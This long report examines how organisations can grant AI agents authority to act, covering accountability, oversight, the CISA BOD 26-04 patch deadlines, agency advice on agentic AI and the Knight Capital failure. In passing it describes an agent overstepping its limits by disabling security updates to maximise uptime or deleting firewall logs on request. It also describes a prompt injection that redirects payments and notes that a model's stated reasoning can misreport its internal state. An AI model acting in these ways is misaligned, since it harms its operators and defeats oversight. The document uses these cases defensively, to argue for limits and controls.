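# Giving AI agents authority to act at operational speed: the accountability organisations need first

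## What it means to give an AI agent authority to act

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A chatbot can draft a payment instruction for a person to send, while an agent connected to the bank can send the payment itself, check the result and go on to the next invoice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write software.

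Much of the appeal of giving an AI agent authority to act is speed. At operational speed, the agent acts too fast for a person to examine each action before it takes effect. An organisation that wants this speed loses the safeguard of prior review, so it must decide beforehand what the agent may do, who answers for it and how someone can stop it. The pressure to skip these decisions is strongest where waiting does harm, as when attackers are exploiting a flaw that an uninstalled security patch would close. Paying invoices is less urgent, and it makes a good first example because the cost of a wrong payment is easy to see.

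### Capability, access and authority

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery note, posts it to the ledger and pays it through the bank. The agent's capability is what it can do given suitable tools, which may include much more than paying bills. The same model could probably negotiate a discount or forecast the company's cash. Its access is what its credentials technically let it do. If the finance team has given it an ordinary corporate banking login, it can pay any account anywhere, up to the balance. Its authority is what the organisation has decided it may do, within stated limits and for a stated time. In this case, the company might authorise it to pay matched invoices from known suppliers, up to $5,000 each.

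A good test score or a working login does not show an agent's operators what the company has decided the agent may do, though either is easily mistaken for that decision. The score is only partial evidence of capability, since Reid and colleagues distinguish succeeding under given conditions from reliability, which is succeeding consistently over repeated trials. The login shows only that someone issued it.

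The gap between what an agent can access and what it is authorised to do matters most when someone attacks the agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, discuss the "confused deputy", a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. An attacker might try this by adding an instruction to an invoice's small print to pay a different account. If the agent's login can pay only accounts already on the supplier list, the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction. This is the case for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

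Access can never match authority exactly, though. A bank can enforce a $5,000 payment limit, but it does not know whether the goods arrived. Part of any grant of authority depends on the agent following its instructions, or on a separate check, and the company ought to know which part.

### The grant as a record

Written out, the invoice agent's authority fits on half a page. The figures below are illustrative.

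| Part of the grant | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, match them to orders and deliveries, post them, pay them, send queries to suppliers. It may not add a supplier or change bank details. |
| Limit per action | $5,000 per payment |
| Limit in total | $200,000 of payments per day |
| Conditions | The supplier is on file, its bank details are at least 30 days old, and the invoice agrees with the order and the delivery note. Otherwise the agent holds the invoice for a person. |
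| Expiry | The last day of the quarter, or earlier if the accountable owner revokes the grant |
| Accountable owner | The head of accounts payable, entered by name |

The daily limit caps the total the agent can pay out in a day, which the limit per payment cannot do. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions an hour and a fault turns every one of them into a payment of $5,000. Each payment is within the limit per payment, so without a daily limit the company would lose $1 million in an hour. With a daily limit of $200,000, payments stop after the fortieth, twelve minutes in.

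*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a small grant with the same structure. Alice, the accountable owner, lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires at the end of that period, and Alice can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. Cryptographic credentials can carry a record of such a grant between systems, but someone has to decide what the record contains first.

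Revoking a grant of authority is also different from switching an agent off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work, separates the mandate, which is the agent's revocable authority to act for someone, from the operational power to keep the agent running or shut it down. Different parties can hold the two powers, as when a software vendor runs the agent and a customer holds the mandate. If the invoice agent came from a vendor, the head of accounts payable might cancel its authority on a Friday evening and then find that only the vendor's support desk can halt it. The company therefore needs a stop mechanism, which is a way to halt the agent and withdraw its credentials that the agent cannot alter and that someone in the company can reach.

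Tomašev and colleagues write that a delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, along with a specification of roles and boundaries. They distinguish narrow tasks, which the agent carries out to a strict specification, from open-ended ones, where it may set its own sub-goals. The delegator can still monitor the agent, revoke its permissions and replace it mid-task, and the two sides agree on the terms of monitoring before work begins. An agent that delegates part of its task to another agent may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If the invoice agent asked a second agent to translate a German invoice, the second agent would get the document but no access to the bank.

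Most of the proposed framework applies easily to the invoice agent, except for the idea that accountability moves to the agent along with the task.

### Who answers for what the agent does

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word for almost anything good about an institution, but this narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability exists.

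Suppose the invoice agent pays the same $4,800 bill twice. The head of accounts payable has to explain this to the finance director, who can ask why the matching rule let the duplicate through. If the answer is poor, the director can narrow the grant, mark down the manager's appraisal or give the job to someone else. This example contains every element of the definition. The consequences need not be severe, and the director need not impose any. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition because they hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being answerable from merely supplying information. The word "consequences" is deliberately mild, and it covers rewards as well as informal damage to a reputation.

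A complete log of everything the agent did is not accountability under this definition, although many organisations would call it that. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition, because openness does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. For a log to support accountability, someone must have a duty to read it and someone must have to answer questions about it.

It also shows why the agent cannot take the actor's place. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always match its internal state, so the explanation may be a poor guide to what happened. Consequences are a harder obstacle. Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025), points out that an AI system lacks legal personhood, so nobody can sue or imprison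 it. It also has no salary or career to lose. Retraining it or switching it off may prevent a repeat, but this does not penalise the agent, and the company still bears the loss.

Tomašev and colleagues try to build in consequences for agents. In the markets they envisage, an agent posts a financial stake before starting work and loses it if the work fails, and a damaged reputation cuts its future earnings. But the person or firm that funded the agent would bear the loss, so the arrangement holds that funder to account. A grant of authority therefore needs an accountable owner: a named person who must explain the agent's actions, whom others can question about them, and who bears consequences.

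*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the classic argument for doubting that it is fair to put a person in that position. We hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual specifies what it will do, so an operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer answers for defects. This arrangement fails for a learning machine because it changes its own rules while running. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour, because the lift had adjusted itself to traffic in the building, and the operator gave no wrong command. Nobody had enough control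 to be justly blamed, which is what Matthias means by a responsibility gap.

Agents add to the worry about who is responsible, since one agent's output may pass through several others before anything happens. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". One reply, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) takes from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is that what we call the machine's act is often something the machine and a group of people did together. On this view, the users who supervise the system and the developers who design it can share responsibility for the act.

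For an organisation deciding whether to deploy an agent, the gap is narrower than it looks. The argument depends on nobody being able to predict the particular act, but the head of accounts payable could cap payments at $5,000 without predicting which invoice the agent would pay twice. She can answer for that cap, for the conditions she set, and for leaving the agent running after the first complaint. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. The remaining harm falls inside sensible limits and could not have been foreseen by anyone, and societies already spread losses of that kind through insurance and taxation.

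Blaming the wrong person is worse than finding nobody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and whoever designed it.

Elish's fullest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish objects that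 this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged pipes, though she does not claim the operators did nothing wrong. She sees the same pattern forming around the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

An accountable owner can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had no power to prevent. This happens when the company records a manager as the owner but the engineering team sets the limits, procurement chooses the vendor and only the vendor can stop the agent. To prevent this, the owner must be able to refuse or tighten the grant of authority, see what the agent has done and stop it. It also helps to separate the accountability of those who use an agent from that of those who build and tune it, as McKinsey does in *Accountability by design in the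 agentic organization*. If a badly built matching module caused the duplicate payment, the people who built it should answer for it alongside the manager.

### Where oversight can sit

Oversight means checking what an agent does and intervening when it goes wrong. It can happen before, during or after an action. With prior approval, a person or a separate system must permit an action before it runs. With monitoring, the agent acts freely while someone watches and can halt it. With review afterwards, people examine completed actions and correct any errors they find.

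Having a person approve each action in advance is the most reassuring arrangement, but it is the first to fail as the pace rises. Suppose the invoice agent takes 200 actions an hour and each needs two minutes of proper review. Every hour of operation then requires 400 minutes of review, so the company needs almost seven full-time reviewers for one agent, even if they never pause. A single reviewer would clear 30 actions an hour while 170 pile up, leaving 1,360 waiting after an eight-hour day. To keep pace, that reviewer could spend only 18 seconds on each action. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests drift into approving by habit. A reviewer who does so is also badly placed when something goes wrong, because the record will show that a human approved the action.

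Matthias observed in 2004 that if every machine could have a human expert checking its decisions, nobody would need the machines.

Companies can keep prior approval workable by requiring it for fewer actions. If the conditions in the grant let 180 of the 200 actions through and send 20 to a person, review takes 40 minutes an hour, which one reviewer can manage with time to think. This works only if the conditions select the right 20. Separate software can also check the other 180, testing each payment against the limits and blocking those that fail. It can keep up with the agent, but it enforces only the limits that someone thought to write down.

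Monitoring scales better, because one person can watch many actions. Its weakness is the delay between the first wrong action and the halt. If the person on duty takes half an hour to notice and stop the runaway payments described earlier, 100 will have gone out, worth $500,000 if there is no total limit. The watcher's skill can also fade. Tomašev and colleagues recall an old paradox of automation, that people who no longer do the routine work lose the familiarity with it that they need in an emergency. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that interacting agents can produce.

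Review afterwards is the cheapest of these arrangements and does not slow the agent. It suits actions that can be corrected. A monthly reconciliation may be enough for a duplicate payment to a supplier of ten years' standing, but it would come too late to recover money sent to a fraudster who has closed the account.

### Why the error rate is not enough

How much authority an agent can safely have depends on how often it makes mistakes, which companies tend to ask about, and on how much harm each mistake does. That harm depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake and how far it spreads.

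A reversible action is one whose effects someone can undo within a known time and at a known cost. A payment that the organisation could only probably recover does not qualify. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. In their scheme, a failed reversible task can go to another agent automatically, while a failure in an irreversible and critical task must trigger an immediate halt or a call to a person. The blast radius is the most damage that one wrong action, or a run of them, can do.

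Two versions of the invoice agent each take 1,600 actions in an eight-hour day. The first makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, but every mistake is a duplicate or misposted payment to a known supplier and costs $30 of staff time to fix. That comes to 16 mistakes and $480 a day, which the company can afford. The second makes a mistake only once in 10,000 actions, a hundred times less often, but it has too much authority because it can also change suppliers' bank details, and the company sends out $2 million in a single monthly run. It makes a mistake about every six working days. Most will be harmless, but one that writes a fraudster's account number across the supplier file just before the monthly run could cost the company most of the $2 million, with no certainty of recovering it.

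Average error rates also mislead because an agent's mistakes come in runs. A human clerk's mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another, but an agent that misreads a new invoice format is likely to misread every invoice in that format. An error rate measured over months with few mistakes is little help in estimating how long a run could be. The definition of blast radius therefore includes a run of actions, and the grant caps the daily total.

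Singapore published a framework for companies deploying agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations following it should weigh the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, its autonomy, and how much error its field can tolerate, and should set checkpoints that need human approval. Tomašev and colleagues similarly would let routine, reversible work run on standing permissions, but would grant access for high-stakes work only for the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They would also start agents with caps on transaction value and let them earn wider authority through their record, but they concede that an agent can build a good record by taking only easy work. Even a thousand correct payments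 of $50 would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can handle a payment of $50,000.

### Old management or new

Experts disagree about whether this amounts to a new kind of management. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." Of the panel, 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. The panellists were invited experts responding to a deliberately provocative statement, so their reasons are more useful than the percentages, which describe only the panel.

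Those who agreed mostly cited speed, scale and opacity. Shelley McKinley, chief legal officer at the software platform GitHub, said that today's workflows "were not built with the speed and scale of AI in mind". Jai Ganesh of Harman International said that companies set limits for human staff too, but leave most of them unspoken and rely on the judgement of managers and workers. For an agent, somebody has to state explicitly which decisions it may make and when it must escalate, and getting those limits right is hard.

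Several of the dissenters objected to the premise. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF said that the people who make and deploy software are accountable for its decisions, and that the software itself cannot be. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, argued that managers have always delegated to people whose decisions they could not fully predict, and have kept accountability by setting clear boundaries and paying attention to outcomes. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said that we already govern nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation, and that calls for new models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable human.

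The dissenters are right about who should be accountable, and few of the majority's reasons contradict them. Shah's examples do not fit his conclusion well, however. Elish drew her two main cases from nuclear power and aviation, Three Mile Island and the Air France crash of 2009, and both involved plenty of people who could be named. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked an accurate gauge. Dias's comparison with ordinary delegation is also weaker at operational speed. A new clerk who misunderstands the payment rules makes a few mistakes before a colleague notices, and will usually query an invoice that looks odd. The agent can repeat one misunderstanding 200 times in an hour. The grant of authority therefore has to set numerical limits where a manager could once rely on common sense, and many companies have not set them. MIT Sloan, summarising a later report from the same partnership,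 says that enthusiasm for agents exceeds organisations' readiness for them and that accountability is among the unresolved questions.

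## The three-day patch order and the advice to limit agents

The invoice agent could hold a doubtful payment overnight with little harm. Security patching leaves less time, because attackers can learn of a flaw from the release of its patch. Usually a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes a patch and publishes it with a notice describing the problem. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, a number in a public register of software flaws. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one, work out what changed and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Meanwhile, customers have to find out which of their machines run the program, test the patch, get permission and install it. Any machine still unpatched when the exploit works is open to attack. Sometimes attackers find the flaw before the software's maker does,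 and the attacks begin before there is a patch.

### A shrinking interval

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that raised fears that the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes was about to shrink sharply. *CISA BOD 26-04* (Petrunov, 2026), a post for the patching vendor Action1, reports that in controlled research the model found previously unknown flaws on its own and exploited many of them. One flaw had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. A model that finds flaws in bulk gives every organisation more patches to install. If it can also turn a new patch into a working exploit within hours, each patch becomes more urgent.

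Both pressures predate Mythos. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out that for decades the number of published flaws has grown and the time taken to exploit them has shrunk.

It is uncertain how short the interval has become. One published version of the 2026 average is about 9 hours, and another is about 20. Petrunov gives a different measure, from Action1's own research: attackers used 28.3% of flaws with publicly available exploits within 24 hours of disclosure. Action1 sells automated patching, and the percentage excludes flaws without a published exploit.

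An average also covers only the attacks that have already happened. Suppose researchers disclose ten flaws on 1 March, and attackers exploit five of them after one day and the other five after 180 days. An analyst working in April sees five cases and reports an average of one day. By December the same ten flaws give an average of about three months. Any average for 2026 published during 2026 is therefore likely to be too short. It also leaves out the flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority, since Carpenter puts the share with publicly known exploitation at about 1%.

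Organisations can take only limited comfort from that 1%, because they do not know beforehand which flaws will be in it. Both versions of the average are also far shorter than the time most organisations take to patch. The difference between 9 and 20 hours matters mainly for deciding whether a person can still approve each patch before attackers arrive.

### Four questions and a deadline

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is cautious about AI, warning that attackers' use of it "may further narrow" the time defenders have to react. Since 2021 CISA has kept the KEV catalog, a list of software flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. Under an earlier directive, agencies generally had two weeks to fix each new entry, whether the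 affected machine faced the internet or sat deep inside the network. The new directive sets the deadline by asking four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or only partial control?

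The agency works out the first answer itself, and CISA publishes the other three. Reliably obtaining login credentials counts as total control, while crashing the program counts as partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people implementing the directive, lists the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into eight rows.

| In the KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline, partial control | Deadline, total control |
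|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

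If total control counts as a "yes", any flaw that meets at least three of the conditions gets a three-day deadline. A flaw in the KEV catalog never gets more than 14 days. Total control alone does not set a deadline, so a flaw that would give an attacker control of a whole machine can wait for the next scheduled rebuild if it meets no other condition.

Anyone writing rules for a patching tool should work from the table, because some summaries get it wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, gives three days for every KEV flaw that allows total control. The table allows 14 days when the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot run automatically. A tool built on that summary would rush some patches needlessly, losing days that could be used to test them.

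Two old flaws that CISA has added to the catalog show how the classification works. CVE-2019-1068 lets an attacker run code on Microsoft's SQL Server database. If the server is reachable from the internet and the attacker gains total control, three of the answers are already "yes", so the deadline is three days with a check for compromise, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. CVE-2015-3246, a flaw in the Linux component libuser, is useful only to an attacker who is already on the machine. If the computer is internal and the whole attack can't be automated, the deadline is 14 days. The website ComplianceHub reports that CISA set these same deadlines when it listed the flaws.

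The libuser flaw also shows a limitation of the scheme. The exposure question covers the machine but not how an attacker would reach the particular flaw. If the flaw's impact counts as total, it would fall into the three-day class on a public web server, even though an attacker would first need another way into the server.

### When the clock starts and what stops it

Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the full text of the order, which sets the deadline in calendar days. The three days start when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog or when the agency finds it on a machine and updates the federal dashboard, whichever comes first. A flaw that CISA lists on a Friday evening is due on Monday.

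An agency can comply by installing the patch, retiring the system, or taking it off the internet so that it no longer counts as exposed. Disconnection lengthens the deadline in six of the eight combinations that involve an exposed machine. The deadline stays at three days for a KEV flaw that attackers can automate to gain total control. Disconnecting a server is often easier to reverse than a bad patch, but the service is unavailable until someone reconnects it.

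For the most dangerous KEV flaws, the agency must also carry out what the directive calls forensic triage, which means examining the machine for signs that attackers got in before it was patched, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the timetable that CISA recommends in its accompanying guidance. Within two hours of the KEV listing, staff identify the systems that might be affected. By the 24th hour they have copied the evidence, including data in memory that is lost when a computer loses power. They have also applied the critical patches and begun to isolate the affected systems. They start analysing the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

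The order of those steps matters when delegating them. An agent whose only goal was to install patches quickly could restart a machine and erase its memory before anyone had copied the evidence. The agency would then meet the patching deadline but be unable to tell whether it had an intruder.

### Whom the order binds

The directive covers the information systems of federal civilian agencies, including systems that others operate for them. It excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It binds contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review. CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the same approach but cannot compel them.

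Cloud providers face a separate obligation through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. A FedRAMP notice (2026) makes its own new rules on flaws mandatory from 7 December 2026, the same day the directive's full table takes effect for agencies. FedRAMP had planned to wait until June 2027. A provider that misses the date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan that all agencies will know about, and after that FedRAMP will revoke it. A private company that wants to keep its government customers therefore has a strong commercial reason to patch on CISA's timetable.

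FedRAMP is also stricter on one point, because providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise. For a KEV flaw that gives an attacker partial control of an exposed server, a provider has 14 days if it has evidence that the attacker must work by hand, and three days if it does not. FedRAMP does not require a full repair if the provider mitigates the flaw so that attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet.

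### From 43 days to three

Most organisations patch far more slowly than this. According to CyberScoop's account of Verizon's 2026 data breach report, the more than 13,000 organisations covered fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The security firm Qualys contributed an analysis of more than a billion anonymised remediation records to the report over four annual editions, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

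Forty-three days is about 14 times the shortest deadline, but this slightly overstates the gap. Verizon's median covers KEV flaws generally and measures complete patching, while the three-day deadline applies to a narrower class and an agency can sometimes meet it with a mitigation. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research into flaws, so attackers' use of AI does not explain the decline.

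CISA's evidence that three days is feasible comes from one agency. When CISA applied the new scheme there, only 1% of flaws needed a patch within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. This supports the directive's main idea of freeing up time by deferring most of the work. But one agency may not be typical, and 1% can still be a lot. At that rate, an agency with 200,000 open findings, counting each flaw on each machine separately, would have 2,000 to patch within three days.

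The data needed to sort flaws into classes are also incomplete. CISA's directive promises published ratings for every CVE, but Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had them when the directive came out. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings. Carpenter, who works for a different vendor, agrees that coverage has been partial and adds that few if any commercial scanners could use the ratings to set priorities. Until coverage and scanners improve, staff have to judge many flaws by hand before they know how long they have to fix them.

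Getting permission takes time too. Carpenter expects large organisations to struggle to meet the three-day deadline, particularly those with a change advisory board, a committee that reviews changes to computer systems. If the board meets every Thursday, a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday will be overdue before the next meeting. A standing approval, which is permission given in advance for a defined class of changes, would remove that wait, and the board would still decide what belongs in the class.

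Testing is harder to shorten. In a staged release, the organisation applies a change to a small group of machines first and extends it to others only if those keep working properly. Petrunov writes that Action1's product waits seven days by default before moving from one group to the next, so a three-stage release would take at least two weeks. A customer can cut the wait to hours or minutes for an urgent patch. The same checks still run, but a fault has less time to appear before the patch reaches more machines.

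As of early October 2026, the full table is two months from taking effect, so there is no record yet of how well agencies comply with it. Agencies must already follow the due dates that CISA attaches to KEV entries. The directive requires CISA to reassess the timelines formally once a year and to keep studying whether new technology or new attacks justify shortening them, but it does not mention lengthening them.

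### Two pieces of advice about agents

The directive does not tell agencies to use AI agents. In response to the same pressures, however, the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and the software security foundation OWASP published a briefing in April 2026 on how to become "Mythos-ready". They urge organisations to use agents widely in defence, set up a permanent vulnerability operations team and speed up governance. A permanent team makes sense if urgent flaws arrive every week, because otherwise an organisation has to keep pulling people off other work. The call for faster governance applies to decisions about agents as well as patches, because a company that takes six months to approve a defensive agent will keep patching at its old pace until then.

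CISA had itself endorsed more restrictive advice six weeks before the directive. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering simpler options for repetitive work, such as dropping tasks of little value.

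The agencies sort the dangers into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the system up, as when software checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again.
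- Behaviour risks concern what the agent does in pursuit of its goal. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools, through which one agent's false output can become another's input.
- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through so many agents and scattered logs that nobody can trace the mistake.

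The agencies say an organisation should write legal accountability and ownership of the risk into its policies, and clearly assign responsibility for errors. They do not specify what powers the responsible person needs, so a company could follow every rule and still create the kind of crumple zone that Elish described.

The agencies are more specific about human approval. They say the people who design or operate the system, never the agent itself, must decide when an agent needs permission. A person must approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and a request to delete logs must wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies would accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

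Progressive deployment means starting an agent with little access and autonomy and adding more as people learn its limits. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen its scope, and narrow it again after failures. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

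### Whether an organisation can follow both

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating patching as one task. An agent could look up each new flaw, find the machines that have it, apply the table and draft a request for approval without changing anything. This work is low-risk by most standards, and a missed detail or slow handover during it can use up the first day. But a current list of an organisation's unpatched machines would be very useful to an attacker, so even a read-only agent needs tight control over where its output goes.

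Installing patches on ordinary staff computers is a middle case. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) claims that most high-risk findings are on non-critical machines like these, which suit automated patching. Qualys sells patching tools, but the claim is plausible because most organisations have many more laptops than critical servers. The six agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Installing a patch on 50 laptops first, with a tested way to remove it, could reasonably count as low-risk. It would not if the agent had broad access. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a patching agent deletes firewall logs on request because its permissions allow it.

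The two recommendations conflict on servers that face the internet. These servers include many of the machines for which a delay is most dangerous, but a bad patch can cut off customers or staff. Many patches also require a restart, which is close to the system resets that the agencies want a person to approve. An organisation that follows the agencies' advice cannot let an agent patch these servers on its own judgement, however urgent the flaw.

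Meeting a three-day patch deadline may not require an agent with authority to act at operational speed. Suppose all 2,000 urgent findings in the earlier example fall due at once and 40 patches would fix them. If a person spends half an hour deciding on each patch, approval takes 20 hours of work, which two people could finish in a day and a half. The agent could then install each approved patch on the servers named in the request, without a person examining all 2,000 installations one by one, which would not be feasible. A committee that meets weekly would be too slow for the deadline, but 40 decisions in three days is still far slower than operational speed.

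So an organisation can meet the three-day deadline and follow the cautious advice if it has people on duty at weekends and lets them approve each patch rather than each machine it is installed on. The agencies do not say whether a standing approval, given before anyone knows which flaw it will apply to, would count as the prior human approval they require, and for a high-impact change it would be generous to read the advice that way.

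The "Mythos-ready" briefing has a stronger case if attackers do arrive within 9 hours, because meeting a three-day deadline would often mean patching after the break-in. Staff on call could still approve patches for the worst few flaws overnight, but they would have little time for testing, and 40 urgent patches in one night would overwhelm them. Speed alone is a reason to automate, but automation doesn't require an AI model. A conventional patching tool can install an approved update at three in the morning by fixed rules, and it won't treat a stray instruction as part of its task. An agent adds most in interpreting incomplete information, such as whether an odd log entry is a sign of an intruder, and those judgements are harder to check quickly.

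When CISA reviews its timelines, it could shorten the most urgent deadline from three days to one. If the advice on agents stayed the same, the 20 hours of approval work in the example would then need a team working around the clock.

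## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: fast automation without limits or staged release

Automation can do a great deal of damage before anyone steps in, even without an AI model, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike found in 2024. Knight's software split up customers' orders by rules its programmers had written, and CrowdStrike's system sent out a file its engineers had prepared. Both cases show what happens when software acts faster than people can check it, without the added question of why an AI model made a particular choice.

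### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the router's failure, and its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail.

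Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

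The new code was meant to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff an error message that named the router and read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them, so nobody acted.

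Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse because those servers also still had Power Peg, which then began to run on them.

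By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. Its own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and it later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it. The malfunction also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

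### What the market access rule already required

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that reject an order before it enters the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or exceed sensible limits on price and size. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these controls, with a narrow exception that does not cover the financial limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

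Knight failed most of these requirements.

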